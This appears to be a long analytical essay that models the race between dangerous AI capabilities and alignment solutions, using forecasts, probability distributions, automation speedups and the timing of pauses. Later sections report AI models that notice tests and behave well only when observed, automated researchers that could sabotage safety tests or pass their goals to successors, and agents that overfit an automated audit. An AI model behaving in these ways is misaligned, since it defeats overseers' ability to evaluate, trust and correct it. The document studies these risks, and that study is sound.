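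Capabilities research may also have long chains of serial steps, as another commenter noted. If so, a safety project that happened to advance only the easily divided parts of capabilities research would hardly move the danger date, and Soares's complaint about such projects would be much weaker. Trammell's argument is mainly about AI research with such chains, and it implies that serial steps could postpone the danger date without anyone trying to delay it.

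AIs that do research would change both terms of the formula. They could make N enormous, and Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some computations in an experiment must also wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. However, AIs that think faster or better than people could finish each theoretical step sooner, so a chain of steps that would take human theorists 25 years might take AIs far less time. An estimate of S based on the history of mathematics or physics could therefore be much too long.

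Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied the size of these limits. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. A similar experiment on alignment problems would be more useful for a deadline model, but progress on those problems would have to be as easy to measure. Without such results, anyone converting extra staff into years should do the calculation at least twice, once assuming the longest chain fits before the danger date and once assuming it does not.

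## Putting uncertainty on both dates

If people knew both dates exactly, one extra year would either prevent the catastrophe or achieve nothing. Nobody knows either date, so an extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe by some number of percentage points. The reduction depends on how uncertain the dates are as well as how far apart they seem, and it can be close to zero even when catastrophe is very likely.

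### A year is worth the chance of missing by less than a year

Treat the gap as an uncertain quantity with a probability density f, a curve whose area between any two values is the chance that the gap lies between them. Catastrophe follows if the gap is positive, so the chance of failure is the area to the right of zero:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(G > 0) = \int_0^{\infty} f(g)\,dg$$

A delay of d years changes the outcome only in futures where the solution would have come up to d years late. The chance of failure therefore falls by

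$$P(0 < G \le d) = \int_0^{d} f(g)\,dg \approx d \cdot f(0)$$

For a short delay, or an equally short safety acceleration, the benefit per year is f(0), the density of the gap at zero.

An extra year raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the probability that the solution would otherwise arrive less than a year late. Someone who is almost sure of catastrophe may expect the solution to arrive a decade late, and would then have little reason to make sacrifices for one extra year.

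Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected gap is three years and that uncertainty about it follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The gap then has about a two-thirds chance of being within σ years of three. If Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, the chance of failure is Φ(3/σ) without a delay and Φ(2/σ) with a one-year delay.

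| Standard deviation of the gap (years) | Chance of failure, no delay | Chance of failure, one-year delay | Reduction (percentage points) | Density at zero (points per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 61.8% | 57.9% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

(The reductions come from unrounded figures.) Three people could agree that the solution will probably come three years late, yet their estimates of the value of an extra year could differ by more than a factor of four. If the standard deviation is one year, the solution will almost certainly come more than a year late, so one extra year would not be enough. Success is much more likely with a standard deviation of ten years, but an extra year is then unlikely to change the outcome because the solution could come decades early or decades late.

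The density at zero is a good estimate of the value of a full year in the bottom two rows but a poor one in the top row, where the density rises from 0.4 points per year at a gap of zero to 5.4 at a gap of one year.

A year matters most when the race is close. If the standard deviation stays at three years and the expected gap varies, the same calculation gives:

| Expected gap (years) | Chance of failure, no delay | Reduction from one year (percentage points) |
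| --- | --- | --- |
| −6 | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| −3 | 15.9% | 6.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 13.1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 9.4 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 2.5 |

An optimist who expects safety research to finish three years before dangerous AI arrives has more to gain from a one-year delay than a pessimist who expects it to finish six years after. So a person's probability of doom is a poor guide to how much that person should give up for a delay.

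The benefit of one year of delay is also a poor guide to the benefit of several. With a standard deviation of one year, the first year of delay removes only 2.1 percentage points of risk, but the second removes 13.6, and the third and fourth remove 34.1 each. A four-year delay would cut the chance of failure from 99.9 to 15.9 percent, while multiplying the first year's benefit by four would give a cut of less than nine points. With a standard deviation of ten years, each of the four years removes about the same amount of risk.

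### Why the value peaks where the spread equals the expected gap

For a normal distribution with expected gap μ, the density at zero is

$$f(0) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

A marginal year is worth most when σ = |μ|, which follows from setting the derivative of its value with respect to σ to zero. For example, if the expected gap is three years, the value peaks when the standard deviation is also three years.

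The shape of the bell curve explains this. Widening the curve lowers it within one standard deviation of the centre and raises it further out. In the example, zero is three years from the centre. While the standard deviation is below three years, more uncertainty therefore makes a near miss more likely. Once it is above three years, more uncertainty makes a near miss less likely and gaps of ten or twenty years in either direction more likely.

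The value of a full year peaks at a slightly lower standard deviation, about 2.5 years, where the year is worth 9.7 points. The peak is lower because a full year also covers gaps between zero and one year, which are closer to the expected gap.

At the peak, the density is about 0.24/μ. So if someone uses a normal distribution and expects the solution to come ten years late, a marginal year adds at most about 2.4 percentage points to their estimate of the chance that it arrives in time, however uncertain the dates are.

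The spread of the gap combines the spreads of both dates. If the dates are independent, then

$$\sigma_G^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_C^2$$

while dates that tend to rise and fall together make the gap less uncertain than this. The wider of the two spreads dominates. If the standard deviation is ten years for the solution date and three for the danger date (both invented), it is 10.4 for the gap. Learning the danger date exactly would reduce that only to ten. The solution date probably is the more uncertain of the two, partly because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. Forecasters nevertheless put most of their effort into the danger date.

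### Skewed dates, and dates that may never come

Real forecasts are rarely symmetric, because AI cannot cross the threshold in the past but could take decades longer than expected. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, with an 80 percent interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, has a similar shape, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

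Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which makes it possible to estimate how much a one-year delay would help. The forecast puts 28 percent of the probability in the current term, 35 percent in the next, which ends in January 2033, and 13 percent in the one after that. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers were certain to solve alignment in early 2031, in the middle of the next term. A one-year delay would then reduce the chance of failure by almost nine percentage points, the average probability per year in that term. If the solution were certain to come in 2035, failure would be more likely, but a one-year delay would reduce its chance by only about three points. In most of the futures where dangerous AI arrived before the solution, it would arrive more than a year before, so the delay would be too short to prevent failure.

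A long tail also makes the average gap a misleading summary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger date is exactly five years away and the time to a solution follows a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the time is normal), with a median of eight years and a two-thirds chance of falling between about 3 and 22 years. A year of delay then cuts the chance of failure by 6.8 points, from 68.1 to 61.3 percent. But the few very long outcomes raise the average time to a solution to 13.2 years, so the expected gap is 8.2 years, which suggests that the solution will come too late. An analyst who kept the same average and standard deviation but used a normal distribution would estimate that the year of delay cuts the chance of failure by only 2.1 points, less than a third as much. That distribution would also imply a 22 percent chance that somebody has already solved alignment.

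The value of a short delay depends on how likely safety research is to finish soon after dangerous AI arrives. A one-year delay would not help in the worst cases, whether the research finished 30 years late or 300.

In an extreme case, nobody ever solves alignment. Let q be the chance of that. The chance of failure becomes

$$q + (1 - q)\,P(G > 0 \mid \text{a solution exists})$$

and every estimate of what a year is worth shrinks by the factor 1 − q. In the running example with a standard deviation of three years, a 20 percent chance that the problem has no solution raises the risk from 84.1 to 87.3 percent and lowers the value of a year from 9.4 to 7.5 points. The expected gap also stops being a usable number, because any chance of an infinite wait makes the average infinite. A median still works, as long as q is not too large.

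Existing alignment methods could also turn out to be enough, in which case a year adds nothing either. Some researchers now believe this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. It also describes David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, whose estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell in January 2026 from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models pretty well aligned and is still very worried about future ones. If there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is already good enough and a 20 percent chance that it is impossible, the year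 in the running example is worth 0.6 × 9.4, or about 5.6 points.

### Early attempts to combine the two dates

In 2022, a modeller with a background in health economics surveyed people concerned with AI risk about both dates. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. On the medians alone, the solution would come three to six years too late.

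The modeller started from Carlsmith's 2021 model, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe and does not track which events happen first. With the survey's answers, it gave a 9.8 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The modeller then drew dates at random from the answers and simulated the race thousands of times, so that alignment came first in some runs and catastrophe in others. The estimated risk fell to 6.7 percent. About a fifth of the respondents had put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and the comparison of medians does not reflect this.

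Part of the fall of about a third occurred because, in some simulated futures, a different disaster, such as a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, came before the AI catastrophe and was counted instead. The simulation also treated alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely, and the modeller assumed that respondents who gave no date for it thought it impossible. Still, two medians a few years apart are very weak evidence about which event will come first when both dates are uncertain by decades.

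The modeller also compared futures in which AI arrives in 2024 with futures in which it arrives in 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, and each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI. The modeller doubted that the simulation was sophisticated enough to support that last figure.

A tenth of a point is about a hundredth of what a year is worth in the running example with a standard deviation of three years. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions. A deadline model treats catastrophe as certain if the solution is late, but in the simulation a late solution usually doesn't lead to catastrophe, because catastrophe also requires every other step to go wrong. The survey dates were also spread over decades, so each year had little probability, and many of the simulated futures had no possible solution.

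A rough calculation shows that these differences are large enough. With an illustrative expected gap of five years and standard deviation of 20, a year removes 1.9 percentage points of risk if lateness always means catastrophe. Multiplying that by the survey's 10 percent risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, and by an assumed 50 percent chance that a solution exists, leaves about 0.1 points. This is closer to the simulation's figure than such a crude calculation should be expected to get, and the simulation's figure is an average over almost five decades, not the value of the first year.

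The estimated reduction in risk per year of delay can be small even when the overall risk is high. One forecaster, writing before 2025, put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50 percent. The estimate was 55 percent if AGI arrived in the 2030s and 50 percent if it arrived between 2040 and 2060. The midpoints of those periods are 15 years apart, so the risk falls by about a third of a percentage point per year. The forecaster thought timelines barely mattered in futures where ordinary safety efforts would be enough. However, these estimates compare futures in which AGI happens to arrive at different times, and a deliberate delay could do more good if people used it well.

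Another attempt began in the summer of 2022, when fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety and drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. They then tried to do the same for alignment, but very few of them had ever analysed when researchers would solve it. The timelines of those who gave one ended in 2037. The organisers modelled the date of a solution as a normal distribution centred on that year, with a standard deviation of ten years, and drew dates for AGI from a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people. The solution came before AGI in 58.7 percent of the draws.

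The organisers used the result to adjust an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They started with 28.7 percent, the average estimate from 24 researchers, and reduced it for each year according to the chance that a working solution would exist by then, assuming that a solution would be effective 90 percent of the time. This probably counts alignment research twice, because researchers who estimate the chance of catastrophe have normally already allowed for the possibility that somebody solves the problem in time.

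The calculation drew the solution date from a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which implies a chance of about 7 percent that researchers had already solved alignment before 2022 without anyone noticing. A commenter objected that the organisers had drawn the two dates independently, which is unlikely to be realistic. The organisers agreed and said that the calculation was only an illustration. Still, if the dates are independent and the solution date has that distribution, the density of the gap between them can't exceed 0.04 per year anywhere, so one year is worth at most four percentage points.

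Forecasters on Metaculus also predicted the order of the two events directly. According to the April 2022 Metaculus essay *AI safety and timelines*, they gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve the control problem (alignment, or another way of keeping AI under control) before the first AGI. Their median date for AGI was 2037, the same year the London group had chosen for alignment.

The difference between 10 and 59 percent shows how unsettled the solution date was. The London calculation used a weaker definition of AGI, which should have made success less likely, since weaker AI arrives sooner. A forecast of which comes first is also not enough to work out how much an extra year would raise the chance of success. With a normal distribution, a 90 percent chance of failure could mean an expected gap of 3.8 years with a standard deviation of three, and an extra year would then add 7.2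 percentage points. It could also mean an expected gap of 12.8 years with a standard deviation of ten, and an extra year would then add only 1.9.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked leading figures in AI safety by what year there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI. They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Several readers pointed out that a meeting like this attracts people already worried about AI.

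The five years between 2031 and 2036 reflect how much people's best guesses about the danger date differ, but not how unsure each person is of their own guess. Kokotajlo's interval in early 2026, for example, was more than 20 years wide. Using the five-year range as the measure of uncertainty would overstate the value of a year in a close race.

Adding medians can also mislead. In 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for a weak form of general AI, with superintelligence following 28 months later. Adding the two gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the first fully general AI, November 2030. The questions had different forecasters, but medians generally don't add up this way even when the forecasters are the same. The middle half of the probability for fully general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

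Forecasts of the danger date then moved sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Responding to that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large AI speed-up by November below 4 percent. Such a surprising outcome suggests that the earlier distributions were too narrow.

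The same kind of error seems to have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that experts, superforecasters and the general public had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. An analyst could reasonably move the danger date earlier, but there is no comparable record for the solution date, so nobody can tell whether forecasts of the gap between the two dates have the same bias. Forecasters also still disagree about timelines. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of revised timelines, has a separate section for the many sceptics.

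Forecasts about solutions are much scarcer, and most do not give a date. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), forecasters predicted how many experts will think that year's alignment techniques are sufficient. The median was 30.6 percent, from only 33 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question on general AI. NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, sets a deadline of June 2027 for solving superintelligence alignment, and forecasters later gave this a 1 percent chance. But a company could solve the problem without announcing it, or announce a solution that does not work.

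Two people have come closer to forecasting both dates. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will find the solution while capabilities are rising rapidly, but gives no probability for when they would succeed.

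Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 percent chance of AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge work by 2034, and a 50 percent chance that within ten years of its arrival humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This "point of no return" is close to the threshold that a deadline model needs. The post compares it with the arrival of the least intelligent AI that could solve alignment, which can do the work in time if it comes first. In the author's most likely scenario, automated alignment researchers as good as top humans appear in the early 2030s and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, which leaves several years for the work. The post gives no distribution for when these researchers would finish.

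None of these forecasts gives a distribution for both dates using the same dangerous system and a stated standard for success. A survey could avoid some of the difficulty by asking directly how likely it is that a good enough alignment method will arrive *within a year after* the first AI that could permanently take power from people. If being late leads to catastrophe, the answer is how much a one-year delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe, whatever the shape of the distributions and whether or not the dates are independent.

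## When the two dates move together

The danger date and the solution date can be connected in two ways that people often confuse. They are *correlated* if common causes move both of them, as when better AI research tools bring both dates forward. The solution date is *causally dependent* on the danger date if delaying dangerous AI also delays the solution, for instance because safety researchers have to wait for the models they need. Correlation changes the chance that the solution comes too late, and causal dependence makes a delay less effective at lowering that chance.

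### Correlation hurts the side that is behind

If ρ is the correlation between the two dates, the variance of the gap is

$$\sigma_G^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_C^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_C$$

The last term takes out the uncertainty that the dates share. In the running example the expected gap is three years. Suppose now that each date has its own standard deviation of three years (all of these numbers are invented):

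| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap (years) | Chance of failure, no delay | Chance of failure, one-year delay | Reduction (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.2 | 76.0% | 68.1% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 |

Alignment research is three years behind, so it finishes first only if something unexpected helps it by more than three years relative to capabilities research. A cause that moves both dates equally doesn't change the gap, so correlation makes failure more likely. If alignment were three years ahead instead, correlation would lower the chance of failure, from 24.0 percent at a correlation of 0 to 15.9 percent at 0.5 and 1.3 percent at 0.9.

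A year's delay becomes more valuable as the correlation between the two dates rises to about 0.66, where the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and less valuable beyond that. If the correlation were perfect, the solution would come exactly three years late, so a one-year delay would achieve nothing and a three-year delay would remove all the risk.

Correlation matters less if one date is much more uncertain than the other. With a standard deviation of ten years for the solution date and three for the danger date, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the standard deviation of the gap only from 10.4 to 7.4 years and raises the chance of failure from 61 to 66 percent. The solution date is probably the more uncertain of the two, so the table likely overstates how much correlation raises the chance of failure.

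### When a delay also delays the solution

The *dependence share*, k, is the part of a year by which the solution date slips when the danger date moves back a year. After a delay of d years, the gap is

$$(A + kd) - (C + d) = G - (1 - k)\,d$$

A year of delay therefore closes the gap by only 1 − k years, while a year of safety acceleration still closes it by a full year. The two are equally valuable only when k is zero. In the middle row of the table, a k of 0.5 cuts the value of a year's delay from 9.4 points to 4.4. If k is 1, delay doesn't help, however long it lasts.

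Gaining one year on the gap takes 1/(1 − k) years of delay, which is two years if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. Very long delays may not be possible. Carlsmith expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain, because countries could pull out after a change of leadership and nobody has a good way to verify limits on research into algorithms.

The value of k depends on what happens to safety research during the delay. If safety research runs at 70 percent of the speed it would have had without a pause, each year of the pause sets it back about 0.3 years, so k is about 0.3. If companies reassign capabilities researchers to safety and the work runs at 120 percent, k is −0.2, and each year of delay narrows the gap by 1.2 years. A badly designed halt could push k above 1. If a ban stops all safety experiments for a year, but secret capabilities work continues and the danger date moves by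 only six months, k is 2 and the gap grows by six months.

Amodei complained that a slowdown in 2023 would have left researchers studying models too weak to be informative, which implies that k was close to 1 at the time. If developers make up some of the lost time after a pause, as people who worry about stored-up progress predict, the factor 1 − k applies only to the delay that remains.

The correlation between the two dates does not determine k. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal spreads, a forecaster who learns that the danger date is a year later than expected should also expect the solution 0.9 years later. This is because the late danger date is evidence that AI research tools are weak, which is bad for alignment too. If a treaty causes the delay, the tools are unaffected, and k could be zero. Postponing the danger date could also hold up safety research completely even if the two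 dates were uncorrelated, as they would be if everyone knew the danger date exactly.

### Whether automation locks in a lag

AI tools are the most important common cause, because they may soon do most of the research in both fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if past returns to research continue and no other bottleneck appears.

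Some alignment researchers worry that if alignment lags behind capabilities research when AI begins to automate both, it will stay behind. Speeding up both fields equally would not change which one is ahead, so alignment can overtake capabilities only if AI speeds it up more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capabilities research needs five more years at today's speed and alignment research needs eight. After two years, automation makes both ten times faster. Capabilities research then has three years of work left and finishes in 0.3 years, while alignment research has six left and finishes in 0.6 years. To finish first, alignment research would need more than twice the speedup that capabilities research gets. If automation came after four years instead, capabilities research would have one year of work left and alignment research would have four, so alignment research would need more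 than four times the speedup.

Automation preserves the order of the two dates but shortens the gap between them. In the example, the gap shrinks from three years to 0.3 years, or less than four months. A four-month delay at that stage would close it, provided that alignment researchers kept their automated help during the delay.

The lock-in argument could fail in three ways. The first is that AI might speed up alignment more than capabilities, since capabilities research has depended heavily on adding hardware and alignment depends more on ideas. People who make the argument reply that companies rely on hardware partly because careful engineering is expensive, and that cheap AI engineers could get much more out of the same chips. They add that there are far more capabilities researchers for AI to assist. This last point seems to count the same advantage twice, because the larger workforce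 is already part of why capabilities research is ahead.

Companies might also move their automated researchers to alignment. Defenders of the argument answer that companies planning to do this would already be spending more on alignment. Several companies will probably automate research at about the same time, so the companies with most of the automated capacity would all have to switch. A company that switched alone would fall behind, because better capabilities speed up later research more than better alignment does.

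Finally, alignment, or an agreement to slow down, might turn out to be easy. Defenders reply that people tend to underestimate problems like alignment, and that the record on similar problems, such as computer security, is not encouraging. Their reply is a reason for caution more than evidence that alignment is hard.

### How much AI speeds up each kind of research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on capabilities research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, described in *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025,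 and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Because experiments also need computing power, overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that the pace of progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5 times.

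This bottleneck could favour alignment. If computing power did not limit alignment research at all, making researchers 3.5 times as productive would make alignment research 3.5 times as fast, but capabilities research only twice as fast. Alignment's speedup would be 1.75 times as large, close to the factor of two it needed in the example. But this assumes that AI helps both kinds of researcher equally, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

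*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make work easier to speed up with AI. Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so the paper forecasts that most capabilities areas will become ten times faster before safety research does. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

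The ratings behind those averages are more informative. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for quality of feedback and safety research 3.4, since it is much easier to tell whether a model has become better at coding than whether it has become more trustworthy. Safety research scores higher, 8.1 to 4.5, on how far labour rather than computing power limits progress. These two differences nearly cancel out, and doubling the weight on the second factor would shrink the overall difference from 1.24 points to about 0.15. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warns that the results are sensitive to the weights, so it is weak evidence for which field AI will speed up first, but better evidence that the answer depends mainly on feedback and computing power.

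AI agents already do well at alignment research that has a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for people overseeing AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 percent of the difference between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method then recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

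*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a broader experiment from August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven behaviours for which experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the agents outperformed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

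The comparison favors the agents, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. Those methods may also have had hidden drawbacks. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general capabilities could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

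In a further test, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the score, so the score may overstate how well the model behaves. The result is still a large advance on the April experiment, whose best method did not carry over to a production model.

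We cannot calculate from any of these results how many months the solution date would move. The researchers chose problems they could score, and the solution date may depend on a different kind of work. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test of a remedy take much longer.

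*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for pessimism. Much alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure it and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous AI a chance to take over and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. AI agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans are least likely to notice, so even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but false case that the next model is safe. In a deadline model, people would then believe that the solution date had passed when it had not.

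Some of the indirect evidence is already hard to trust with current models. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. In about 1 percent of transcripts, the model mentioned that it was being tested, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 percent. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get an undeserved good alignment score, whereas the ability to write working code is much harder to fake.

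Some safety work is nevertheless getting much faster. The post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes AI agents becoming far more useful over six months, even for fairly conceptual work, and predicts larger gains for experiments. AI probably speeds up the measurable part of alignment research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research, and the rest considerably less. If so, automation alone will not reverse the order of the two dates, and may make safety research lag further behind.

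### Moving automated labour to alignment

Alignment does not need a larger boost from AI if companies give it a larger share of their AI labour. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic cautioned that this share understates the effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Still, the share leaves a lot of room to shift resources to safety.

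Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each field's speed is proportional to its share of computing power. Raising the safety share from 6 percent to just over 11 percent would then double the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research, which is the increase alignment needed in the example. Raising it to 30 percent would multiply the relative speed by 6.7. Serial work and duplicated effort would make the real gain smaller, but even a much smaller gain would be large compared with plausible differences in how useful AI is to each field. Reallocating computing power therefore looks like the weakest point in the lock-in argument.

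If one company made this shift alone, its competitors would continue to bring the danger date closer. But its alignment research could still bring the solution date forward for everyone if it published the results and the others used them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage the shift with tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power, which would reduce the cost of going first. A harder problem is that the automated researchers may be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues describe how such agents could sabotage safety tests or pass their own goals on to their successors, in which case giving them more of the alignment work would do harm.

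The same evidence helps to estimate k. If existing models can do most of the remaining alignment work, a ban on training stronger ones would barely slow safety research, as long as companies may keep running the models they have. Sonnet 5's work on a slightly stronger model suggests that existing models can do this work for failures researchers can measure. A ban would also barely slow safety research if the remaining work is theory that people must do themselves. But if only AIs stronger than today's can solve the hard part, a ban on building them delays the solution too, and k is close to 1 for as long as the ban lasts.

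## Choosing when to delay while the safety field is growing

If the safety field grows by a fixed percentage each calendar year and the delay is not later lost, a pause now adds exactly as much safety research as an equally long pause just before the danger date, even though more people will be working on safety by then.

### Why an early and a late pause can be equal

Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment in the first year, the field grows 25 percent a year, and the danger date is five years away (all invented numbers). Before the danger date, the field does

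$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1.25^5 - 1}{0.25} \approx 8{,}200$$

researcher-years of work. A one-year pause moves the danger date to the end of year six, whether developers pause after the first year or after the fifth. Either way the field gains a sixth year, when it has about 3,050 people.

An early pause adds a year of research just before the deadline, when the field is largest. Its value therefore depends on the size of the field at that point rather than during the pause, because the people in the field during the pause would have worked that year anyway.

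This result depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the field grows as fast as usual during the pause, that none of the delay is lost before the danger date, and that a researcher-year is equally useful whenever it happens.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

People may join the field because new AI models impress or frighten them. If growth depends entirely on visible AI progress, a one-year pause after year one keeps the field at 1,000 people for another year and adds only 1,000 researcher-years, compared with about 2,440 for the same pause after year five.

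That difference can decide whether a solution arrives in time. A solution that takes 10,000 researcher-years arrives seven months too late without a pause, three months too late with an early pause, and three months before the deadline with a late pause. The early pause helps less because it holds back the field's growth, which delays the solution by about eight months, a dependence share of 0.67. The share for the late pause is only 0.15.

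A pause could also make the field grow faster than usual, for example if it convinced governments that the danger was real. An early pause would then be better, because the extra recruits would have more years to work. With 40 percent growth during the pause, an early pause yields about 4,280 researcher-years and a late one about 3,420. The better time to pause therefore depends on whether the field grows faster or slower than usual during the pause.

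An early pause loses value if developers catch up afterward, while a late pause leaves them no time to do so. Suppose developers recover a fifth of the remaining delay with each further year's worth of AI progress. After four years' worth of progress, a one-year delay would shrink to 0.8⁴ years, or about five months.

Late research may also be more useful because researchers can study models that are nearly dangerous. Suppose work done with year-five models is twice as useful. A late pause then gives the field an extra year with those models, rather than with the much weaker ones available during an early pause.

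| Assumption | Researcher-years from a pause after year one | Researcher-years from a pause after year five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal growth, lasting delay | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| Field grows half as fast during the pause | 2,030 | 2,750 |
| Field does not grow during the pause | 1,000 | 2,440 |
| Normal growth, developers catch up | 1,250 | 3,050 |
| Normal growth, work with year-five models counts double | 3,660 | 6,100 |

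Most of the plausible changes favour a late pause. But the table assumes that people know when year five is and can still arrange a pause by then.

### The dispute over early acceleration

People disagree on the same question about safety research that also makes AI more capable. Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour. Critics say that RLHF made models more useful and so hastened dangerous AI. Christiano guesses that this and other early work on language models made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

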